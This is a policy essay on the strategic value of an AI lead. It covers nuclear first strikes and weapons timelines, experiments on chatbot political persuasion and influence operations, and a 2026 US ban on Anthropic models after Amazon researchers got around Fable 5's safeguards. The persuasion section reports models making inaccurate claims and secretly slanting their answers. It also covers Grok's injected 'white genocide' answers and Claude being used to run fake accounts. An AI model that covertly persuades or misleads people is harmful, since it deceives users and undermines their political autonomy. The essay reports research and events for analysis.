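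Cutting the links between leaders and their weapons might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead.

Nuclear strategists disagree about how much an imperfect first strike would achieve. Many academics think that destroying 90% of a large arsenal changes little, since the remaining 10% would devastate the attacker. American policy has long put more weight on limiting damage, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, a state might gain leverage without a perfect weapon if its rival believed the state could survive a nuclear war. Better sensors can't settle this disagreement, because it is mainly about what leaders would accept.

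### From a discovery to a weapon in service

A scientific discovery has to go through engineering, testing, production and deployment before it becomes a usable weapon. Suppose the whole process, including research, takes 20 years, and research takes four of them. If AI makes research ten times faster and the other stages take as long as before, a state has its weapon after 16.4 years, so the whole process is only about 1.2 times as fast.

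The gain is much larger if AI also speeds up design and manufacture. In the table, AI makes research and engineering ten times faster and production four times faster.

| Stage | Without AI (years) | Faster research | Faster research and engineering | Faster production too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Engineering | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Testing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Production | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
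| Deployment and training | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 16.4 | 11.9 | 8.9 |

Testing and deployment now take up seven of the remaining 8.9 years. Better simulations could replace some tests, but a navy would still need to try a new submarine detector in different seasons and waters, against crews doing their best to hide.

Countries have developed major weapons in much less than twenty years. The US Navy approved the Polaris submarine missile in 1956 and sent it on patrol in 1960. The first atomic bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of fission. Both projects had extraordinary priority. Most of the bomb project's cost went to the factories that made the nuclear material, and only about 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

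Pimpale's estimate of a tenfold cost reduction depends on how much of a weapon's price is mental work. In the accounts he uses from two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development make up 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% goes on making and launching the product. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would require AI to remove about 70% to 80% of the remaining costs as well. Some of those are engineers' salaries and overpriced components, so a larger saving is possible, but the costs of welding, materials and launch crews would limit it.

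A rival might need a year or two to deploy nets, decoys and faster trucks, much less time than the leader would need to build a fleet of satellites or fill an ocean with sensors. Winter-Levy points out that large construction projects are also easy to see, so the rival would probably have time to adapt. The danger would be greater if AI advanced so fast that the leader could finish building before the rival reacted.

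Software does not have to follow this long path. A state could use a new model to analyze sonar recordings and satellite images it already has, without building anything a rival might notice. If this revealed where submarines patrol, the state could have a secret advantage within months. However, this would usually involve fielded military AI, from which Sanchez expects only gradual gains.

### What the weapons laboratories do with AI

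The three US nuclear weapons laboratories are Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from all three to use. In July 2025, Livermore made Anthropic's Claude available to its entire staff of about 10,000. That November, Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, under which the Energy Department is to connect the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to AI systems that can help plan and run experiments.

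The department hopes that Genesis will double the productivity of American research within a decade. That goal is ambitious but far below the tenfold acceleration in the submarine example. Meeting it would shorten the 20-year path above by two years.

Livermore's fusion research shows that AI can help scientists predict an experiment's result but cannot replace the facilities and experiments they need. Before an experiment in December 2022, a model that combined machine learning with physics simulations estimated a better than 70% chance that the experiment would produce more energy than the lasers delivered. It did, but the scientists needed a laser facility that had taken 12 years to build, and the model had learned partly from earlier experiments there.

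Production is a harder problem. Congress required the Energy Department to be able to make at least 80 plutonium cores for warheads a year by 2030, and officials have acknowledged they will miss the date. They already know how to make the cores but are short of suitable buildings, equipment and trained workers.

Pat Fitch, the deputy director of Los Alamos, told Pruet and colleagues that the most important thing was to turn AI into real advances as fast as possible. He was thinking of the economy as well as defense. He said the country that worked quietly and then produced fusion power or a $500 electric car could "own the economy of the world".

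Evidence that AI can make discoveries became much stronger in 2026. AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and found the weaknesses in encryption that alarmed American officials. Pimpale also cites discoveries in physics, and expects advances in engineering to follow because AI's abilities have improved at similar rates in many fields. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, wants to compress the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25.

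Mathematics is the most favorable case, though, because a computer can check a proof within hours and nobody has to build anything. A new alloy has to survive heat, salt water and years of use. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Pruet and colleagues quote, also object that AI may make good predictions from wrong theories, and that researchers might then keep those theories for longer. The discoveries of 2026 weaken the argument that AI only rearranges what people already know, but they give much less evidence about how soon it will produce equipment that works at sea or in orbit. Systematic measurements of AI's effect on science are still scarce.

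### What the American nuclear monopoly bought

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. If a monopoly on a weapon brought political dominance, the effect should have been clearest then, because the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union made few concessions while the United States had a nuclear monopoly. It rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and supported the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June, it blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers, the type that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, to bases in Britain, although these aircraft could not carry such bombs. The blockade continued for ten more months. The monopoly may still have had some effect, since Soviet forces did not attack the aircraft supplying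 the city. The monopoly also probably reassured Western Europeans, who faced a much larger Soviet army.

The United States had limited leverage partly because it produced bombs slowly. It had only nine in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949, a committee of American officers concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Winter-Levy adds that American leaders did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor, and doubted that the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack.

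The American nuclear monopoly also ended sooner than expected. American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. A country with an AI lead of months could not count on a weapons monopoly lasting four years, as the American one did.

An AI-designed weapon might bring more leverage if the leading state could mass-produce it immediately. Pimpale thinks a state able to win a nuclear war could reshape the balance of power without fighting one. But that state would be threatening a rival that already had nuclear weapons, which Truman never had to do in those years. To gain more than the United States did, it would need a weapon that worked almost perfectly and a rival that believed the weapon would be used.

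Faster weapons research will therefore probably bring only a marginal shift against Russia or China as long as the leader is months ahead and testing and production take years. Domination would require a much longer lead, automated factories and solutions to several separate problems of detection and defense. North Korea is more exposed because its arsenal is small and it would find it harder to replace forces that became vulnerable. States without nuclear weapons are the most exposed because the leader would not need a perfect first strike against them. Ordinary improvements in missiles, sensors and aircraft could produce a large shift against these states, as they did against Iraq.

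## Can AI persuasion change what other countries do?

Nuclear weapons can protect a country from invasion, but not from a foreign government's attempts to change its citizens' minds. AI could help with those attempts. Chatbots can argue with people one at a time, and propaganda offices can use AI to produce more posts and run more fake accounts. A company can also slant the answers of an assistant that millions of people consult every day. Experiments show that chatbots can change opinions, but nobody has yet shown that a government used AI persuasion to change another country's policy.

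### How well do chatbots persuade?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. When the researchers simply told a model to be as persuasive as it could, it moved opinions by about 8 points relative to a control group. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained. Models were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message.

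*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of chatbots before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American test, more than 2,300 people had chats of about six minutes. According to Smithsonian magazine, Trump supporters moved almost four points toward Kamala Harris after talking to a chatbot that favored her, and Harris supporters moved more than two points toward Trump after talking to one that favored him. The effects in Canada and Poland were about ten points. These are points on a 100-point scale of preference, so a four-point shift does not mean that 4% of voters changed sides. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) puts the larger American effect at roughly four times that of an average political advertisement. About a third of the effect lasted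 more than a month. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, which may not be true in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

AI now persuades people better than experts do in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

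Getting people to act is different from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a seven-minute chat made British adults 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathized with the cause. A foreign government might therefore find it easier to mobilize its supporters than to win over its critics. But signing a petition takes very little effort, and nobody knows whether a chatbot could get people to join a strike or a risky protest as easily.

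### Does a better model persuade better?

An AI lead helps with persuasion only if the best models persuade noticeably better than slightly older ones. A model's persuasiveness seems to depend mostly on how much information it supplies. In the contest with the debaters, the AI wrote 294 words per message, compared with their 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

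Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people feared after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, added less than half a point in the 2025 British experiments. An instruction to use facts and evidence added more than two. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear gain from tailoring, although it found none from conversation either.

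Making chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told a version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that chatbots in the election experiments were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the British researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Participants in the debating study were bad at noticing false claims, so a dishonest government would lose little by making them until someone checked.

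Larger models persuade somewhat better. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much training compute adds about 1.6 points. Later training can matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. With its help, a small open-weight model improved from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A country with weaker models could use the same technique.

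General ability is also a poor guide to persuasiveness. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people. On immigration, chatbots raised support for a policy by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least, even though Grok 4 had scored about twice as well on a difficult test of expert knowledge as an OpenAI model released three months earlier. Instructing the models to use information made Claude more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11, so the best method for one model may work badly for another.

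The same experiments provide some evidence that newer models persuade better. Grok 4, the only model used in both, had a smaller effect in the second experiment, perhaps because every chatbot then had to argue against the participant's own view. The newer version of Claude in the second experiment did about as well as the older version had in the first, which suggests that it was more persuasive. The margins of error are wide, though. A lead of a few months probably adds a point or two to the effect of each conversation, and a rival could make up for that by holding more conversations.

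### Propaganda on a larger scale

Governments used fake accounts long before they had chatbots. AI lets them write more posts in more languages and give each account a convincing personality. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described 399 pages of leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the state. The documents describe a system that tracks public debate, creates online personas and uses AI to write their posts. They also indicate that GoLaxy worked on Hong Kong and Taiwan and had collected profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. The company denied the account. The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to do, but they don't show that it changed anyone's mind.

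AI companies can see how some influence operations use their models. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X for clients with political aims in several countries. The operator used Claude to write the posts and to decide when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral.

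OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models, in 2024, covered five, including Russian, Chinese and Iranian ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. A later Chinese operation did better, placing Spanish-language articles that criticized the United States on mainstream Latin American news sites, according to a February 2025 OpenAI report.

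These reports may understate the problem, because the most successful operations are probably the hardest to catch, and OpenAI and Anthropic cannot see what people do with open-weight models. American operations have also struggled to find an audience. In 2022, Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described pro-Western fake accounts that had spent years criticizing Russia, China and Iran. Most of the accounts' posts received no more than a handful of likes or shares.

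The best measurement of a large foreign operation dates from before generative AI. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied whether accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency had influenced Americans during the 2016 election campaign. They surveyed about 1,500 people several times and matched their answers to the posts in their Twitter feeds. They found no meaningful link between seeing Russian posts and changes in attitudes or voting. About 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of those who saw many Russian posts were already strong Republicans. Users also saw roughly 25 times as many posts from national news media as Russian ones. The study covered only one platform and could not measure the effect of the emails that Russian hackers stole from Democrats and leaked, which newspapers and television covered for weeks.

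AI would have made those Russian posts cheaper to write, but not given them a larger or less partisan audience, and writing them doesn't require a frontier model. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert operations now use AI for two-way conversations. These may be more persuasive than posts, but operators still have to find people willing to talk.

Some propaganda may influence people through chatbots even if few people read it directly. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. One of its English-language sites had only about 1,000 visitors a month. NewsGuard suspects that the network writes for chatbots, which could pick up its articles in training or through web searches. When NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false stories from the network, they repeated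 the stories 33% of the time. A later academic test in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found that chatbots repeated such claims in only 5% of answers, mostly on obscure subjects that reliable sources had not covered. NewsGuard had chosen stories that the network was already promoting, so its figure is a better guide to the worst case than to ordinary use.

### The assistant people consult by default

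A lead in AI would matter most for persuasion through assistants that people already use, because these already have their users' attention. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users look for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). If people prefer the most capable assistant, a country with an AI lead could gain a large foreign audience without any propaganda effort.

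Chinese models show how a government can shape the answers AI gives. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". For *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 political questions. Models from DeepSeek and Baidu refused to answer about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused less than 3%. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. CAISI is an American agency, but Pan and Xu's results are consistent with its finding.

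American models have political leanings too, although researchers have mostly studied them in terms of American parties. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter et al., 2024) found that 18 models preferred the Democratic presidential candidate to the Republican. In the same study, 935 registered voters discussed the candidates with a model that had not been instructed to persuade them, and the Democrat's lead among them grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The US government did not ask for this leaning, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality.

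Potter's participants had to talk about politics, which most users seldom do. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a more realistic test with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The secret campaign shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The secret campaign probably had less effect partly because the subject rarely came up.

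A country could also lose its audience if users noticed the slant. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began mentioning claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours, and Grok's developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. Omissions are harder to notice than added claims, and Kalla did not test them. An assistant that never mentioned a government's abuses might influence people over many years, particularly on foreign subjects they know little about.

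Open-weight models, which Chinese companies have spread around the world, give their makers less control over answers. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. But many businesses will use a model unchanged, because removing a slant takes work and they may not know the model has one.

### From opinions to votes

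Persuasive chatbots can affect an election only if enough voters talk to them. We can estimate the overall effect by multiplying the average effect on each person by the share of voters reached. If a chatbot raises support for a candidate by three percentage points among a tenth of voters, it adds 0.3 points to the candidate's overall share.

Some American campaigns tried AI text messages before the November 2026 midterm elections. Tadepalli cites one campaign's report, from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. The table combines these figures with Kalla's effects, on the generous assumption that an exchange of texts works as well as a conversation in an experiment.

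| Method | Share of voters reached | Effect on those reached | Effect on all voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI texts, if every reply leads to a full conversation | 1.7% | 21 points | 0.36 points |
| AI texts, if only long exchanges count | 0.17% to 0.34% | 21 points | 0.04 to 0.07 points |
| Chatbot conversations with a tenth of voters | 10% | 3 points | 0.3 points |
| Slanted assistant that half of voters use | 50% | 1 point | 0.5 points |

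The slanted assistant has the smallest effect on each person but the largest in total, because it reaches so many people. That estimate assumes that all chatbot users rely on the same slanted assistant, and Kalla measured opinions about a policy, which usually change more easily than votes. If the conversations took place five to ten months before the election and their effects faded as they did in the debating study, the 0.3 points in the third row would shrink to less than 0.05.

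Poland's 2025 presidential election was close enough for a small shift in votes to change the result. Karol Nawrocki won the second round by about 370,000 votes, or 1.8 percentage points. Each person who switches sides narrows the margin by two votes, so about 185,000 switchers, or 0.9% of voters, could have changed the outcome. A chatbot that switched the votes of 3% of the people it reached would have had to reach about 30% of voters.

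Money would not be the main obstacle. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that AI persuades an American voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. At those prices, persuading 185,000 Polish voters would have cost $9 million to $14 million with AI and $18.5 million without it, a difference a government would hardly notice. In practice, the cost per voter would rise steeply, because the first people to respond are the easiest to reach. Simon also considers getting people's attention harder than persuading them.

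The midterms produced little sign that AI messages changed results. Tadepalli points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, since polls can be wrong for many reasons and ads differ from conversations, but it does make a large hidden effect less likely.

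### From votes to policy

Foreign governments have a long record of interfering in elections. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 national elections between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) tried to help one side. In *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016), he estimated that this help raised the favored side's vote share by about three percentage points on average. A swing of that size from winner to loser would have changed the result of seven of the 14 American presidential elections from 1960 to 2012.

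AI persuasion would not necessarily have the same effect, because the interventions Levin studied involved much more than messages. Governments paid for campaigns, trained party workers, promised aid and threatened to withdraw it. Open interventions helped more than secret ones. One likely reason is that voters can respond to a public promise or threat, though they will believe it only from a state with money or military power. A state that used AI to spread a promise of aid would still have to supply the aid.

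A foreign government may successfully intervene in an election and still not get the policy it wants. In 1996, the United States supported a $10 billion International Monetary Fund loan to Russia before an election that Boris Yeltsin won. His government still opposed NATO's expansion and its 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. Poland's president can veto laws, but Donald Tusk's government stayed in office after its candidate lost the presidential election to Karol Nawrocki.

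Public opinion can also affect policy between elections. In 2003, the United States offered Turkey billions of dollars in aid to let it launch part of its invasion of Iraq from Turkish territory. Most Turks were against the plan, and in March it failed in parliament by three votes. A foreign campaign that strengthened public opposition even slightly could change the result of a vote that close. But such close votes on questions of that importance are rare, and a government can't easily predict them.

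### Persuading officials

A state could try to influence decision-makers directly instead of shifting mass opinion. AI can imitate the voters whom politicians listen to. Sarah Kreps and the political scientist Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. The response rate for the AI-written emails was less than two percentage points below the rate for the students' emails. The experiment did not test whether the emails changed legislators' votes. Politicians who come to expect fake emails may also pay less attention to real ones.

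Officials also ask AI for advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used AI tools, including ChatGPT, for a second opinion. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven models on hypothetical foreign policy crises and found that some, including a Chinese and two American ones, recommended more aggressive responses than others. The models often advised less aggressive action for Russia and China than for the United States and Britain. If many ministries relied on the same model, such a tendency could matter whether or not the model's maker intended it.

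No experiment has shown that a chatbot can change a government's position on something its leaders care about. Ministers have advisers, party interests and intelligence reports, and most know that a foreign company's model might be biased. Influence is more likely on technical questions that receive little attention, such as the wording of a standard, where one tired official may accept an AI assistant's draft.

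### What the targets can do

Blocking foreign services is the simplest defense, and it protects authoritarian states best. China does not allow its public to use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so these assistants can reach few Chinese citizens. Chinese AI companies face far fewer barriers in the United States and Europe, although Italy blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over privacy concerns. The United States may therefore have less access to China's public than China has to the American public, even if American models are better.

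Getting around censorship may change little by itself. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free tools to reach the uncensored internet. About half never used the tools, and free access alone had almost no effect on what students knew or believed. When the researchers also encouraged students to read foreign news for a while, many kept reading it afterward and changed their views. To change views in China, an American AI assistant would need users interested in political information as well as a way past the censors.

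Open societies can warn people about AI persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested warnings on 60 British political issues. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by at least two points on every issue, while a simpler label did little. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short lesson about AI also helped. A covert foreign operation will not include such a warning, so platforms and governments would have to identify the operation before they could warn people.

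The targets can also use their own AI to argue back. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it, and that a later correction reversed the increase. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try. A foreign government can choose a model without such limits, but its messages will compete with those from domestic parties, journalists and the assistants that voters already use.

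An influence campaign can backfire when voters know which country is behind it. In 1946, the US State Department published a book of accusations against the Argentine presidential candidate Juan Perón two weeks before the election. Perón asked voters to choose between him and the former American ambassador, Spruille Braden, and won. In early 2025, Canada's Liberal Party trailed by more than 20 points in some polls. It won the election that April, after its leader had resigned and President Trump had repeatedly said that Canada should become an American state. Voters may also dislike the use of AI itself. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports that British and American respondents penalized campaigns that use AI to contact voters.

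### Could future AI be far more persuasive?

Social manipulation is one of the superpowers on Bostrom's list, and OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted in 2023 that AI would become capable of superhuman persuasion well before it reached superhuman general intelligence. AI has since reached that level of persuasion in text conversations with strangers. None of the 275 people whom Hackenburg and colleagues tested in their main comparison outperformed the AI, so human skill does not set the upper limit on persuasion.

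Other limits are visible, though. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers estimated that combining the best model, training, instructions and tailoring they had tested would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first. A hundred times as much training compute would add only about three points at the rate they measured. People also have loyalties and experience that no argument removes, and they can stop reading. The evidence for a ceiling is still incomplete, because a new training method could make models much more persuasive than past trends suggest.

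A future AI might also persuade in ways that these experiments did not test. Someone who has confided in the same assistant for years may trust it as they would a friend, and Kalla's eight-week study was too short to rule out a larger effect. An assistant that chooses a person's news, drafts their messages and arranges their meetings could shape their views without arguing. A state that controlled such an assistant would have much more influence than any propaganda office, but only in countries that let themselves become dependent on it.

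With the methods seen so far, AI persuasion would only slightly shift the balance between the United States and China. China blocks most of the American services, and the United States has many competing sources of information. The shift could be large in a small, divided country that held a close election on its alliances and relied on one foreign assistant. Even there, the foreign state would have to keep its influence hidden or acceptable to voters long enough for the new government to act.

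## What can a state gain by controlling its allies' access to AI?

A country that relies on foreign AI can be cut off from it. Access control is a government's or company's power to decide who may use a model, chip or cloud service. It gives a leading country more influence over its allies than over a rival such as China, which has its own models and already faces American restrictions. In June 2026, the US government abruptly barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. The ban lasted less than three weeks, and no ally appears to have made a concession to end it, although other countries have made concessions to get American chips.

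### How dependence becomes leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman described the basic mechanism in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Any state can stop trading with another, and this gives it influence if the other would lose much more than it would. In 1938, Nazi Germany bought about 59% of Bulgaria's exports, but these made up about 1.5% of Germany's imports. Germany could replace Bulgarian tobacco far more easily than Bulgaria could replace its main customer.

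Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended this idea to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Many international networks have a few hubs that almost everyone uses, and a state with legal authority over a hub can pressure even countries it trades with very little. The state can watch what passes through the hub or cut others off from it. SWIFT, which carries messages between banks, has been used in both ways. American officials used its records to trace terrorist financing after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. A few American AI companies now hold a similar position.

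A cut-off gives the sender leverage if it hurts the target more than the sender and the target has only poor substitutes. To turn that leverage into a change of policy, the sender must also say what it wants and restore access once it gets it. A government has reason to give in if

p × L × T > C

Here p is the target's estimate of the chance that the sender will act, L is the target's loss per month, T is the number of months the cut-off would last, and C is the cost of giving in, including the risk of inviting more demands. Suppose a country's companies gain $1 billion a month from a foreign model, and its government sees an even chance of a ten-month cut-off. With no substitute, the expected loss is $5 billion (0.5 × 1 × 10). If another model offers 80% of the benefit, the expected loss falls to $1 billion. The government might drop a minor tax to avoid that loss, but probably not a law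 it considers important.

Daniel Drezner found in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that allies concede to sanctions more readily than rivals do. A government that expects more conflicts with the state sanctioning it worries that giving in now will weaken its position next time, so it is more likely to resist. An ally worries less about this. The paradox is that states are most eager to sanction rivals, against whom sanctions work worst.

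One of the clearest cases of a state pressuring an ally also involved access to technology. In 1975, South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from spent nuclear fuel. The United States threatened to withhold financing for a power reactor and warned that the wider partnership was at risk, and South Korea dropped the plan in early 1976. But South Korea also depended on American troops, so the technology was only part of what it stood to lose.

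### Where a supplier can cut access

How fast a cut-off works depends on what the supplier withholds.

| What the supplier withholds | Who can withhold it | When users notice | What they keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The chipmaker, or a government that licenses exports | When they need more or better chips | The chips they already own |
| Cloud computing | The cloud company or its government | Immediately | Data and programs they have copied elsewhere |
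| A model on the developer's servers | The developer, the cloud company or their government | Immediately | Older models and competitors' models |
| A model's downloadable parameters | The developer, but only for future versions | When a better version appears | The version they downloaded |

A state has the most control over chips before they are delivered. Nvidia says its chips contain no remote off switch, so a country that has already filled a data center with them can keep using it for years. The supplier of a hosted model can cut off access much faster, and can also see what users ask. Anthropic stores customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to detect misuse. A government with the legal power to demand such records could learn a lot about foreign companies and ministries, although no public evidence shows that the US government has used Fable's records this way.

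### How Washington cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Before June, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to extend access to its restricted Mythos Preview model to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Anthropic nevertheless gave the Canadian government access in early June, as Rieger (2026) reports in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI in the spotlight*, and offered it to the European Union after weeks of negotiations.

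On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defense.

Three days later, on a Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a license before any foreign national could use either model. The rule applied both inside the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide that night. Its older models stayed available.

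The dispute began after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials on June 11. Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A Bloomberg report republished by NewsTimes (2026) says that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts could be true if he named the danger the law required him to name but offered no evidence for it. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked until American security agencies strengthened their own defenses, which might take a few weeks.

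Accounts differ on what happened before the letter. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026), White House adviser David Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only after he refused. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not heard of any national security threat beforehand. Unnamed sources also said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method, but it was unclear what evidence officials had.

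Anthropic also disputed the danger, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same software flaws. Amazon's method had also produced code that exploited one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. If they were right, the ban withheld little that China did not already have. Officials may still have feared that someone would find a more serious way around the safeguards and gain the full abilities of Mythos 5.

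### How allies reacted

The British government spent the weekend asking for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that officials indicated any relaxation would probably apply to every country. Britain's long alliance with the United States therefore brought it no better treatment than other countries.

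Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "overreliance on certain models" for the situation. In remarks reported by Fortune (2026), he said nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify. He reportedly repeated the warning to leaders of the G7 group of leading industrial democracies, comparing dependence on one AI provider to the risks that led to the 2008 financial crisis.

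At the summit in Évian, France, on June 15–17, President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the ban a "strictly nationalist" reaction. According to Newsday (2026), he warned that American companies could lose value if they switched access on and off, and he promised more money for French AI. Several delegations talked to Lutnick about an exemption for "trusted partners". Diplomats told Reuters that these partners might be countries or companies (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026).

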